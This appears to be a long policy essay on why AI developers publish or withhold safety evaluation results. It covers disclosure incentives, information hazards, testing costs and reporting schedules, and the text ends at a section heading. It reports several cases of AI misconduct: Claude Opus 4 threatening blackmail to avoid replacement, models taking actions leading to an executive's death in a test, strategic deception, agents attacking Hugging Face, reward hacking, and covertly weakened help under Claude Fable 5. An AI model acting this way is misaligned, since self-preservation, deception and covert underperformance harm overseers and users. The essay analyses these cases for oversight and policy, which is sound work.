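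Outsiders attribute more commercial motives to Anthropic. Wendy Anderson, a former US Defense Department staffer, told Goldman that companies known for safety and transparency help shape the rules and win access to the most valuable government work. Jen Weedon, who researches red teaming at Columbia University, thought the team's place in the policy division probably gave Anthropic leverage in Washington. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of regulatory capture, or using fear of AI to get rules that would hurt rivals. Amodei called Huang's comments "an outrageous lie".

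Anthropic uses safety results to sell Claude. Its safety information sheet for business customers cites independent research suggesting that Claude is more resistant to jailbreaks than other leading models. The three highest scorers in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index all sell mainly to businesses, and the same motive may help explain their scores.

A company can want safer AI, friendly regulators and more customers at once, so publishing alone doesn't reveal which motive matters most. Its motives are easier to judge when it publishes results that are likely to embarrass it.

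### The Claude blackmail test

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a 120-page system card. In one test, researchers placed the model in a fictional company and gave it access to emails revealing that a newer system would soon replace it and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. The researchers prompted the model to consider the long-term consequences of its situation, and it frequently threatened to expose the affair if the engineer went ahead. It tried less drastic methods first, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025).

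Anthropic's card included context that many headlines left out. According to IBTimes UK's *New Claude Opus 4 Model 'Threatened to Expose Engineers' in Shutdown Test*, the company described the behaviour as "rare and difficult to elicit", though more common than in earlier models. Quartz quoted the card's conclusion that the concerns did not amount to "a major new risk". But the card also included a finding by an outside group, Apollo Research, that an early version of the model engaged in more strategic deception than any other frontier model the group had studied. Apollo had recommended against releasing that version.

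Goldman reported a strong backlash on social media, where some people said the results made them distrust both the model and Anthropic. She worried that other companies would respond by disclosing less. Her examples of poor disclosure were Google's late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's decision not to publish one for GPT-4.1. Both came before the blackmail coverage, so it can't have caused them. OpenAI has since published unflattering findings of its own, so any deterrent effect is at most partial.

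The coverage made the blackmail look peculiar to Claude. Aengus Lynch, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that "It's not just Claude" and that other companies' models had behaved similarly. The following month, Anthropic published tests of models from several developers. In one scenario, most of the models were willing to take actions that led to an executive's death. Anthropic called that setup "extremely contrived", according to Fortune (2025).

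A developer that reports a flaw its rivals share may reduce trust in every model, including its own, without gaining an advantage over them. Dranove and Jin cite a similar argument about cigarettes, that even the makers of less harmful ones had reason to keep quiet about long-term harm because disclosure could put people off smoking altogether. Anthropic tested rivals' models as well as its own, which at least made it harder for those rivals to benefit from their silence.

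Lasting commercial damage from the blackmail coverage is hard to find. Goldman described Anthropic as a $60 billion startup at the time. Just over three months later the company raised money at a valuation of $183 billion, and by June 2026 it was worth $965 billion. Anthropic might have grown faster without the headlines, but other developers could reasonably conclude that a company can survive a week of bad press.

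### The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic faced its next large backlash in June 2026, after writing in the 319-page system card for Claude Fable 5 that the model would give deliberately weakened help with some advanced AI development without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers began protesting within hours, and the company agreed the next day to make the limits visible, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026).

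The critics included people who usually favour safety disclosures. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, had argued by May 2025 that people like him need information about models to follow what the technology is doing. He now called the hidden limits "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype used to justify monopolistic behaviour.

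An Anthropic spokesperson apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff," but the company kept the limits in place. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company defended the limits partly on national security grounds, saying they stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their own chips.

People objected to the policy, not the disclosure, but might never have discovered the policy if Anthropic had left that paragraph out. A cynical executive could conclude that publishing it was a mistake. For users, the disclosure did what a system card should do, because they learned about a hidden restriction and got the company to reveal when it applies.

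### Lawyers and investors

Legal risk can push a developer to publish results or to withhold them. A detailed system card contains more statements that a regulator could later call misleading, and California's suit against OpenAI alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards. But a developer that conceals a known danger may be in a worse legal position if the danger is discovered.

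If the seller who pays 10 to disclose also faces an expected legal cost of 5 for publishing, the equation becomes t − 15 = t/2, and the threshold below which sellers stay silent rises from 20 to 30. If the expected cost of 5 falls on silent sellers instead, the equation is t − 10 = t/2 − 5, and the threshold drops to 10. Lawmakers who want more disclosure therefore need to make concealment riskier than honest publication. SB 53 does this in part by penalising large developers that fail to publish and protecting reasonable statements made in good faith. It gives developers less reason to publish more than the required summary, because extra detail carries some legal risk and omitting it may carry none.

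*No news is good news*, a theoretical paper on disclosure and litigation, finds that the risk of being sued may also make the market less suspicious of a company that stays silent. If a company could be sued for concealing bad news, its silence is more likely to mean that it has none. This holds only if the bad news has a reasonable chance of coming out, which is doubtful for a test that a developer ran privately.

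Anthropic published the Fable 5 card just over a week after filing confidentially to sell shares to the public. The card could have angered investors, but neither Goldman nor Quiroz-Gutierrez reports a complaint from one. A share sale can also force a company to disclose information, because US securities law makes it liable for misleading statements and important omissions in its registration document. That liability may have prompted Anthropic to acknowledge in its registration document that it had met its AI research threshold, though the company may simply have changed its assessment.

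### OpenAI's economic research

Economic research, like safety tests, can embarrass an AI company. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which summarises a WIRED investigation, reports that the economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025, frustrated by limits on what he could publish. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. Anonymous sources also said that OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing work on harms such as job losses and preferred positive findings.

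OpenAI denied suppressing research. Its spokesperson Rob Friedlander said that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, and that the team studies disruption as well as benefits. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had told staff after Cunningham left that he did not want the company to avoid hard subjects. He argued that OpenAI puts AI into the world and so must "take agency for the outcomes". Landymore reports in *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* that Kwon also wrote that the company should "build solutions" as well as publish.

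Both accounts could be true if OpenAI funds more economic research but holds back the least welcome findings. Kwon's position is reasonable for a company deciding what to work on, but it could delay bad news indefinitely if staff have to find a solution before they can publish a problem. Landymore suggests that OpenAI's investments and reported plans to sell shares give it a financial reason to hide such findings, though he is inferring this from outside the company. Neither his article nor eWeek's identifies a paper that OpenAI blocked, and the dispute concerned economics rather than safety evaluations. The reporting is therefore moderate evidence that some staff felt pressure over unwelcome findings, but weak evidence that OpenAI withheld any particular result.

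Restrictions on publishing can also lead staff to leave. WIRED's sources said at least one other member of the economics team had left in recent months. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, said when he left in October 2024 that it had become hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him. Researchers build their careers partly on published work, so a company that lets them publish should find it easier to recruit them, though a few departures from one company are too little evidence to tell how much easier.

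## Do published results help competitors or people who would misuse a model?

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it cited both competition and safety as reasons for keeping technical details secret. The two reasons justify withholding different information. A test score is of little use to either a rival, who wants to know how a developer built its model, or someone planning an attack, who wants to know what the model can do for them and how to get around its safeguards.

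### What OpenAI withheld about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits details of the model's architecture, including its size, and of the hardware, computing power, dataset construction and training method. OpenAI attributed this to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". The report does describe GPT-4 as a transformer, the standard design for language models, trained to predict text from public and licensed data and then adjusted using human feedback.

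OpenAI published much more about how the model performed. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated bar exam, around the 90th percentile, while the older GPT-3.5 scored around the 10th. The report also includes poor results, such as a rating below the 5th percentile in competitive programming. For standard benchmarks, OpenAI stated how many worked examples it gave the model. It also published a system card and released its software for running evaluations.

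One chart shows how a company can publish a result without revealing the method. OpenAI wanted to demonstrate that it could predict GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from much smaller models. It fitted this curve:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here L is the loss, C is the computing power used in training, and a, b and c are constants estimated from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. The chart sets GPT-4's computing power at 1 and shows the smaller models' computing power as fractions of that. Readers can see that the prediction was accurate but not how much computing power OpenAI used.

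OpenAI didn't specify which reason applied to which detail. A competitor could use the training method, but someone trying to misuse ChatGPT doesn't need to know how many chips OpenAI bought. OpenAI may have worried that publishing the recipe would help others build equally capable models with weaker safeguards, in which case withholding it would serve both purposes. Such details do help other developers. EleutherAI, a research collective, based the training settings for GPT-NeoX-20B on those OpenAI had published for GPT-3 because it couldn't afford to search for the best settings itself.

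### What a rival or an attacker could learn

A system card can reveal several kinds of information, and each is useful to different people.

| What a developer might publish | What a rival could gain | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|
| A score | A target to beat | A hint about which model to try |
| Test questions and answers | A ready-made test, or training data that raises its own score | Possibly some useful knowledge, if the questions concern weapons or hacking |
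| The elicitation method | Ways to get better work from its own models | Ways to get more dangerous help from the model |
| The training method behind a good score | A way to copy the improvement | Little, unless the attacker can train models |
| A weakness that the test exposed | A sales argument, or a reason to check its own model | A way past the safeguards, if the details are specific enough |

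Keeping a score secret offers little protection once a model is on sale, because a rival can buy access and run the same test. The exceptions are results from models that a company uses only internally and pre-mitigation results, which outsiders usually can't reproduce.

Elicitation is harder to deal with because readers need some of the details to interpret a score. Stating that the model had ten attempts and a search tool tells readers a lot while giving rivals almost no help. The full prompts and custom software would be more useful to both rivals and attackers. But a developer that withholds these because its prompts are valuable can't use the same reason to leave out the number of attempts.

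### Google DeepMind's publication rules

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its staff to publish research, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the Financial Times that the company had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy to protect its lead.

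Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that DeepMind's publication rules included a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Staff also found it harder to publish work that could expose weaknesses in products or reveal commercially valuable techniques. DeepMind responded that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies so that its teams could still contribute to the wider field. In Nolan's summary of the response, DeepMind neither confirms nor disputes the embargo.

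Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers also told the newspaper DeepMind had held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Competition explains an embargo on a new technique better than it explains these cases. A rival can't build anything from a poor Gemini test result, so hiding it mainly protects Google's reputation. Publishing OpenAI's weaknesses might even have helped Google. DeepMind may have feared retaliation or not wanted to give attackers a method, but the accounts don't give its reason.

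The Financial Times described rules for research papers, not model cards. Google was late with its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro that same month, but none of these accounts links the delay to those rules. Whatever rules now apply to papers, Google still published a 217-page safety report on Gemini 4 Argon in 2026.

It is hard to tell whether the rules gave Google an advantage. Fortune (2026) reports that Gemini 3 outperformed its rivals in late 2025 and that OpenAI declared an internal emergency in response. It also reports that by August 2026 Google's models were no longer competitive with the best American ones. Many other things changed in that time, including the models.

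The rules may also have made it harder to keep staff. Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks researchers and engineers, found that in the second quarter of 2023 DeepMind hired about 12 of them for each one who left, but in the third quarter of 2026 it hired about two. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules. Current and former staff gave other reasons, including large pay offers, poor morale and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they go public. The comparison begins almost two years before the Financial Times report, so some of the decline may have happened before the rules.

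### Do companies hoard safety methods?

A company might also want to withhold a method for making models safer. The online essay *On closed-door AI safety research* calls this "safety hoarding" and suggests several motives. The company could sell itself as the only safe choice, or get ahead of rivals if regulators later demand better safeguards. It might also hide a method that works but costs too much to use, because publishing it would invite criticism for not using it.

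Companies probably have the strongest incentive to withhold methods that also make a product more useful. For example, a coding model may learn to pass a test by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of fixing the program, which is known as reward hacking. Customers will pay for a model that does this less, so a company has a commercial reason to keep its method for reducing reward hacking private. It has less reason to withhold a method whose only benefit is a slightly lower risk of catastrophe, since customers pay little for that.

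The essay's author is confident that leading companies keep some safety research internal but much less confident about why. The evidence comes from a few current and former employees, who don't all agree. Calvin French-Owen, who had worked at OpenAI, wrote that most of its safety work goes unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, replied that OpenAI publishes most of its work on existential risk, though he later added that his experience might not be typical. Steven Adler, a former employee, said he had met resistance to publishing research that drew attention to such risks. Two Anthropic researchers said that the company generally lets staff publish, but that teams weigh a paper's usefulness against the work of writing it.

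None of these people named a safety method that a company had withheld to beat a rival. Their accounts are good evidence that unpublished work exists, and some evidence of worries about publicity. The commercial motive is mostly the author's inference, and the author thinks ordinary reasons, such as lack of time, probably explain most of the unpublished work.

The essay also relies on a comparison with driverless cars. For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed 12 industry employees about why companies rarely share data on crashes and near misses. The interviewees saw the benefits of sharing, and one called it "crazy" that so many cars in the San Francisco Bay Area were collecting the same data. But they also saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage, and feared that the data would reveal how their companies define a dangerous event, how they build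 their models, where the cars fail and who might be liable.

Driverless-car companies put a lot of work into this data. One interviewee's employer had 600 to 700 people labelling it, and engineers used failures to decide which images to add to the next round of training. A rival with the same data could improve its own cars. An AI company's records of failed tests may be similarly valuable, but a published score summarizes results without including the individual failures a rival could learn from.

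The study has limits even as evidence about cars. Sandhaus and colleagues recorded what employees believed, but didn't measure whether any company had lost business by sharing. One interviewee remarked that "everybody thinks they have a unique competitive advantage", which can't be true of everyone. Driverless-car companies also generally have to demonstrate safety before deploying, so a safety method may be worth more to them than to AI developers.

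AI companies publish a good deal of safety research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 papers on generative AI that leading companies and universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies' safety papers were mostly about alignment and testing before release, the areas where withholding research would be most worrying. This shows that the companies don't withhold all their safety research, but a count of published papers can't show what they left unpublished.

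If companies keep their methods secret, rivals may release models that a known technique would have made safer, and several teams may spend months solving the same problem. Secrecy may also have a benefit, according to the essay, because each company has to employ its own safety researchers, who may then understand the methods better.

### Results that could help someone cause harm

The argument for redacting biology and cybersecurity results is that spreading true information can cause harm, a risk known as an information hazard. Some details could help an attacker directly. Others create an attention hazard by pointing a would-be attacker towards an approach they might not have considered.

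Publishing a model's overall score on a biology test does little to help competitors or people who would misuse the model. A list of the tasks the model did well and badly is more sensitive, because an attacker could use it to decide which parts of a project to give to the model and which parts need human help. Publishing the prompts that got the best answers would be riskier still. These risks can justify withholding the task results and prompts, but they are a poor reason to withhold the overall score.

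Redaction also hinders people trying to prevent attacks. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) argue in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that published results give governments and others time to develop safeguards and defences. A health agency, for example, can't prepare for a capability it doesn't know about. The attention hazard is also smaller when several companies have already announced that their models may help with biological weapons.

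Many cybersecurity secrets are temporary, because the details of a flaw are much less dangerous once users have installed the fix. Nobody can fix a human vulnerability to a virus in the same way, so a developer may have to withhold some biological details indefinitely.

A weakness in a model's safeguards falls in between, because the developer can fix it but may take a while. In June 2026, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by turning off both models for everyone. The company said officials had given it "verbal evidence of a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" of Fable 5, according to Sherwood News. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon researchers had used specific prompts to evade some of the model's restrictions.

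Publishing the jailbreak prompts could have given the method to anyone, and Anthropic said the technique might also work on other companies' models, including GPT-5.5. But with so few details, outsiders couldn't judge whether the jailbreak was serious enough to justify the order. Anthropic or the government could have described what kind of request the jailbreak unlocked and how often it worked without revealing the prompts.

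### Why developers keep test questions secret

Developers have a separate reason to keep even harmless test questions secret. They train models on large amounts of text from the internet, so a model may learn the answers to any test posted there. OpenAI discovered that parts of BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests, had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data, and left BIG-bench out of its reported results. It also found that the training data included a minority of the questions from the exams it used to test GPT-4. For each exam, OpenAI calculated the score with and without those questions and reported the lower one.

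Suppose a model could answer half of a set of 200 biology questions without having seen them before, but 40 of them have leaked and it has memorised the answers. It will get all 40 right, plus about 80 of the other 160, for a total of about 120, or 60%. On a test of that size, the model would appear clearly above a danger threshold of 50%.

In this case, the leak makes the model look more dangerous than it is. A leaked safeguard test has the opposite effect, because a model that has learned to refuse the exact jailbreaks in the test will look safer against new ones than it is.

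Keeping every question secret makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the test is any good. A developer can publish one example with little effect on later scores, since one leaked question out of 200 can change a score by at most half a percentage point. If that question is dangerous, the developer can publish a harmless one of the same type and difficulty. It can also combine public and private tests. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers public biology tests alongside others, including Meta's own proxy test for biological knowledge. Outsiders can examine the public questions, and a much better score on those than on the private ones might indicate a leak, though the private questions could also be harder.

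Some researchers also worry that models could learn to misbehave from training data that describes AI systems misbehaving. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, called this "self-fulfilling misalignment." It could be an argument against publishing results like those of the Claude blackmail test. Turner doesn't think people should stop sharing their views, because silence would remove too little from the trillions of words that models learn from. *On closed-door AI safety research* mentions filtering the training data as an alternative, which would let people keep reading the results.

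### Have companies lost by publishing?

Close competitors publish their safety results, which we would not expect if doing so gave rivals a serious advantage. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all publish results on dangerous capabilities, Meta in its preparedness report and xAI in its model cards. The first three have even reported scores on versions of the same virology test. A company that withholds its own score on such a test needs to explain why disclosure would hurt it more than it hurt those three.

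None of the sources discussed here identifies a company that lost customers or a technical lead because a rival used its published safety results. Anthropic publishes some of the longest system cards and has grown very quickly. In 2025, by Zeki's count, it hired 22 researchers and engineers for each one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI. This doesn't show that publishing helped, since Anthropic also had popular products and could offer recruits valuable shares.

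A more serious problem with this evidence is that companies choose what to publish. They presumably release results they expect to do them little harm, so the lack of visible damage is weaker evidence about what would happen if they published the rest. Damage would also be hard to see. A rival that copied an elicitation method from a system card, for example, would have no reason to announce it.

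There is much better evidence that published methods help rivals than that published results do. Sherwood News notes that Google researchers developed and published the transformer, and that other companies built successful products on it before Google did. That is a reason to be careful with papers about new architectures, but a poor reason to withhold a score, a confidence interval or the number of questions in a test.

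Companies also share some sensitive findings with each other. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded in 2023, drafted an agreement under which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft would share information about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability. It's unclear from the public description how binding the agreement is, and it doesn't appear to cover methods for making models safer. A company that gives a finding to its main competitors can't convincingly claim that it must withhold it from the public to protect itself from them. It could still withhold the finding to prevent misuse or to keep it from competitors outside the group.

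### Delay, aggregation and redaction

Delaying publication works best when information quickly loses its danger or commercial value. A company can describe a software flaw after the fix, or a training technique after using it in a product. Delay works badly for results that people need when deciding whether to use a model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November, so a six-month embargo on Fable 5's safety results would have kept them from readers until its successor was already on the market.

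Aggregation means publishing totals instead of individual results. A single biology score doesn't reveal which tasks a model can do, but it may also hide what defenders most need to know. Suppose a test has 100 questions about recalling facts and 100 about solving laboratory problems. A model that scores 90% on recall and 30% on laboratory problems averages 60%, the same as one that scores 30% on recall and 90% on laboratory problems, though the second model is probably more worrying. The developer could publish a score for each broad category, along with human experts' scores, and keep the individual tasks private.

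Developers can redact sensitive details and publish the rest of an evaluation. Readers can trust redactions more easily when the developer marks what it removed and gives a reason, as California requires for some documents. An independent body, such as a government AI security institute, could also vouch for the missing details, as McCaslin and colleagues recommend. Readers would still have to trust the reviewer, who would need enough confidential access to assess those details properly. But a company could no longer cite one dangerous prompt or one commercially valuable technique as a reason to withhold a whole evaluation.

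## How far do the costs of testing and reporting explain the gaps?

A developer usually pays much less to write up an evaluation result than to run the evaluation. The cost of testing can explain why a developer never ran a test, but of the two costs, only reporting can explain why it withheld a result it already had.

### Computing

The best public figures on computing costs come from tests of agents, which are expensive because a model may take many steps on each task. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or roughly $500 for each model on each benchmark.

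The cost of running an evaluation varies widely. One run of GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, cost between $7.80 and $2,829 depending on the model and the software around it, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). PaperBench, in which an agent tries to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, cost about $9,500 per run. Costs are similar for newer models. *Video2World* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build interactive simulations from videos, gives a cost of about $9,700 for running nine agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, on 222 tasks. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts a single pass through SWE-bench Multimodal, a software engineering test, at more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three frontier models.

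These costs are mostly for capability benchmarks, at the prices outsiders pay for access. A developer running its own model presumably pays less. Published costs can also be badly wrong. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) recalculated the cost of one run listed at $489.29 and got $41.76. The discrepancy came from the accounting for cached prompts (text that a model has already processed, for which providers charge less).

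A single test run can mislead, but repeating the test multiplies the cost. Hugging Face notes that performance on τ-bench, a customer service test, can fall from 60% on one run to 25% when an agent has to succeed on all eight runs. Running Kapoor and colleagues' full set of tests eight times would cost about $320,000, or $36,000 per model. The cost per model is less than 0.1% of the $50 million to $100 million that Hugging Face gives as the cost of training a frontier model.

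Computing costs are therefore a weak excuse for a large developer to run a benchmark only once, but a much better one for a university group or a small startup. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the overall cost of benchmarking was rising even as the price of using a model fell.

### Experts and laboratory trials

Dangerous-capability evaluations can cost far more because someone has to create the tasks. A client asked EquiStamp, a third-party evaluator, to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark using serious, unpublished software flaws. Chris Canal, who runs EquiStamp, would have to buy information about the flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). At those prices, 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran a model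 on the test.

Trials with human participants are also expensive. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site randomly divided 153 novices into two groups, one that could use language models and one that had only the internet. Over eight weeks, they attempted laboratory tasks like those involved in reconstructing a virus from its genetic sequence. The models seemed to help with some individual steps but had no significant effect on whether people completed the three core tasks. This surprised many experts, because OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

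One of the trial's researchers wrote for METR (2026) that it cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. By the same account, two leading biology benchmarks cost comparable amounts, about $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. The researcher thinks the main obstacle to more trials is a shortage of people who can run them, especially the logistics, and that money matters less.

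Time is a bigger problem. Companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release, and four new frontier models came out while Active Site was running its trial. A developer can reasonably say that it could not have completed a trial like this on the exact model it is releasing. It would find it harder to explain running no trial at all over several years, especially since adding another model is fairly cheap once participants are recruited, and several companies could split the cost.

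### Writing, legal review and redaction

System cards have become much longer. The card for Claude 3.5 had six pages of assessment in June 2024, and the card for Claude Mythos Preview had more than 200 pages in April 2026, according to Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026). Longer cards take more work to write, and lawyers and specialists may have to check them for statements that could mislead readers or help an attacker.

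Estimates of the work of reporting to governments give a rough idea of the cost. In 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that developers of the most powerful models send it quarterly reports, including the results of adversarial tests. It expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year across all the companies affected. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, divided this among 15 companies, the maximum number affected, and got 333 hours each. At $100.61 an hour, the rate for lawyers in a California study that he cites, each company would spend about $33,500 a year. Industry groups told the department that its estimate was far too low.

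Rinehart later asked several language models to estimate the work needed to comply with New York's RAISE Act. Writing for AEI, a think tank often sceptical of regulation, he reported estimates of 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year. Estimates from language models are poor evidence of what a company would spend, but even 2,810 hours at the lawyers' rate would cost about $283,000, less than 0.06% of the revenue of a company just above the Act's $500 million threshold.

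Companies that already publish detailed cards face a smaller extra cost because they can use those cards to comply with SB 53, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated that complying with a strict draft of the European law, including requirements beyond reporting, would cost 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model. The group was arguing for stricter rules at the time, so it had an interest in a low figure.

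Redaction takes the most time when the material is sensitive. Specialists might need days to decide whether a set of biology prompts is safe to publish, but deciding whether to state how many attempts the model had does not take that long.

### What OpenAI staff said about unpublished work

Calvin French-Owen's remark that most of OpenAI's safety work goes unpublished prompted an online discussion in 2025 about the reasons. Leo Gao, the OpenAI researcher who had partly disputed the remark, thought incentives explained much of what did go unpublished. In his view, OpenAI rewards people more for putting safety measures into products than for writing papers. He also expected working on long-term risks to bring him fewer promotions and less respect, which he thought would put most people off.

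Others suggested that writing is hard work. One participant, who said they had no inside knowledge, finished only about a third of the essays they had ideas for, even without having to worry about hostile lawyers or being quoted out of context on social media. Another suggested that companies may hesitate to publish preliminary numbers that an opponent could use in a lawsuit, and that removing sensitive details takes time.

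Gao and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, disagreed at first about whether OpenAI had stopped anyone from publishing. After Adler described the resistance he had met, Gao said others probably had been blocked, based on what he had heard from people he trusted, and that he may have been lucky.

This testimony comes from a few people, only some of whom had worked at OpenAI, and it concerns research papers more than system cards. The effort of writing a paper is a plausible reason for leaving a finished experiment unpublished, but effort is a weaker reason for leaving a score out of a card that staff are already writing. If people don't write up results because the company rewards other work, the company can change those incentives.

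### Which gaps could cost explain?

The table applies these costs to information that is often missing from model reports.

| What is missing | What the developer would have to do | Could cost explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory trial of the released model | Recruit participants and run the trial for weeks | Yes |
| Results without safeguards | Test again, perhaps on a specially built version of the model | Partly |
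| Results from repeated runs | Pay for the same test several times | Yes for a small developer, rarely for a large one |
| An example question | Write or choose one, and have a specialist check that it is safe | Rarely |
| A confidence interval | Calculate it from the results | No |
| The number of tasks or attempts | Copy it from the test records | No |

Google said it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it in 2025, so the cost of testing can't explain why the model card came three weeks late. Writing and checking the card might explain part of the delay. In the economic model where sellers pay to disclose, only those with little to gain from disclosure stay silent. Reporting costs of a few hundred thousand dollars should therefore keep very few large developers from publishing, unless they also expect publication to lose them customers or bring lawsuits.

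### Reports at release or on a schedule

A company can't easily buy more time before a launch. Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting days to study a model instead of weeks. One argument against requiring a safety report before release is that everyone working on the launch will press the safety staff to finish it, even if the work suffers.

Developers also use models internally before they release them, and may never release some of them. Someone could steal such a model, or it could cause harm by itself, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the third-party evaluator Apollo Research, wrote that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." Reports tied to releases may give the false impression that a model is harmless until customers can use it.

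One proposal is for companies to report every three months instead. The reports would also cover any internal model that is much more capable than the public ones and has been in use for longer than a set period. Companies could delay some details by a few months to avoid revealing future products. Requiring a report before any internal use would catch risks earlier, but it would make the rush worse, and companies would probably resist describing unreleased models.

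Developers already do some scheduled reporting. SB 53 requires large developers to send California regular summaries of the risks from internal use, though the public can't see these summaries. Anthropic has committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that these reports supplement the model cards Anthropic publishes with each release.

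The main objection to replacing release reports with scheduled ones is that people would start using a product before they could see its evaluation results. If reports came out every three months and releases fell at random times, users would wait six weeks on average, and sometimes nearly three months. Reports every six months would double both waits.

The trial researcher who wrote for METR proposes running laboratory trials perhaps twice a year, with benchmarks covering the models released in between, but only where developers can largely reverse a release. If a trial found a serious risk, a developer could tighten the safeguards on a model it still controls, but it could not recall weights that people had already downloaded. Any fixed schedule also relies on results from an older model as evidence about newer ones, which is safe only if capabilities grow gradually and the safeguards are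 stronger than the older model needed.

Combining a short report at launch with scheduled reports would avoid most of these problems. A developer that tests a model before release already has the results it used to decide that release was safe, so it can publish those on launch day. It can cover laboratory trials, longer analysis and internal models in the scheduled reports.

### Small developers and minor updates

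The case for lighter duties is strongest for small companies because much of the work of reporting is the same whatever a company's size. If a full-time employee works 2,000 hours a year, 1,070 hours of compliance work would take about 5% of a ten-person startup's staff time, but about 0.01% at a company with 5,000 employees.

Jack Clark of Anthropic had warned that unclear definitions in the RAISE Act could affect smaller developers, according to Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*. The revenue threshold in the amended Act, described in Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, partly addresses this concern.

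Revenue is a poor measure of danger, however. A small company's model trained on virology data could be riskier than a much larger company's chatbot. Computing thresholds have a similar weakness. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, has warned that they could catch harmless systems and miss smaller models that pose real risks, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law*.

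The think tank interface estimated that the EU's computing threshold for systemic risk would cover about 33 models, while the EU code's drafters expected its safety chapter to apply to 5 to 15 companies. The two numbers may be compatible, since one company can have several models.

Lawmakers could excuse small developers from expensive tests but still require them to report the tests they do run. A list of those tests, with the scores and the number of tasks, would take little time to prepare.

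Minor updates should also require less testing and reporting, because a developer can't repeat a two-month laboratory trial every time it adjusts a chatbot's tone. It could rerun the cheaper automated tests and report only what changed. But small changes add up. Suppose a developer has to report only when a model's score on a dangerous-capability test is at least five percentage points higher than the previous version's. Five updates of four points each would raise the score from 40% to 60% without requiring a report. If the developer had to compare each update with the last version it had fully reported on, the second update would require one.

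Companies can also stretch an exemption by how they label their models. An "experimental" release could be a two-week trial with 50 invited testers or a product the public can use for months, like the preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro. An exemption based on a release's length and number of users would be harder to abuse than one based on its label.

In 2025, OpenAI said it published no system card for GPT-4.1 because the model was not "frontier". If "non-frontier" means "less capable than the best current model", a model that needed a full report one year could be exempt the next, once better models came out, even though it could still give an attacker the same help. A fixed capability threshold would prevent this, but the developer would have to test the model before claiming the exemption.

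## Can published results create false confidence?

Publishing a result can do harm by reassuring people who ought to be worried, even if it takes little effort and gives rivals or attackers nothing useful. If a model passes a weak safety test and the developer publishes the score, customers may trust the model more than they would have with no score. On this argument, withholding a result is sometimes safer than publishing it.

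### Who makes the argument

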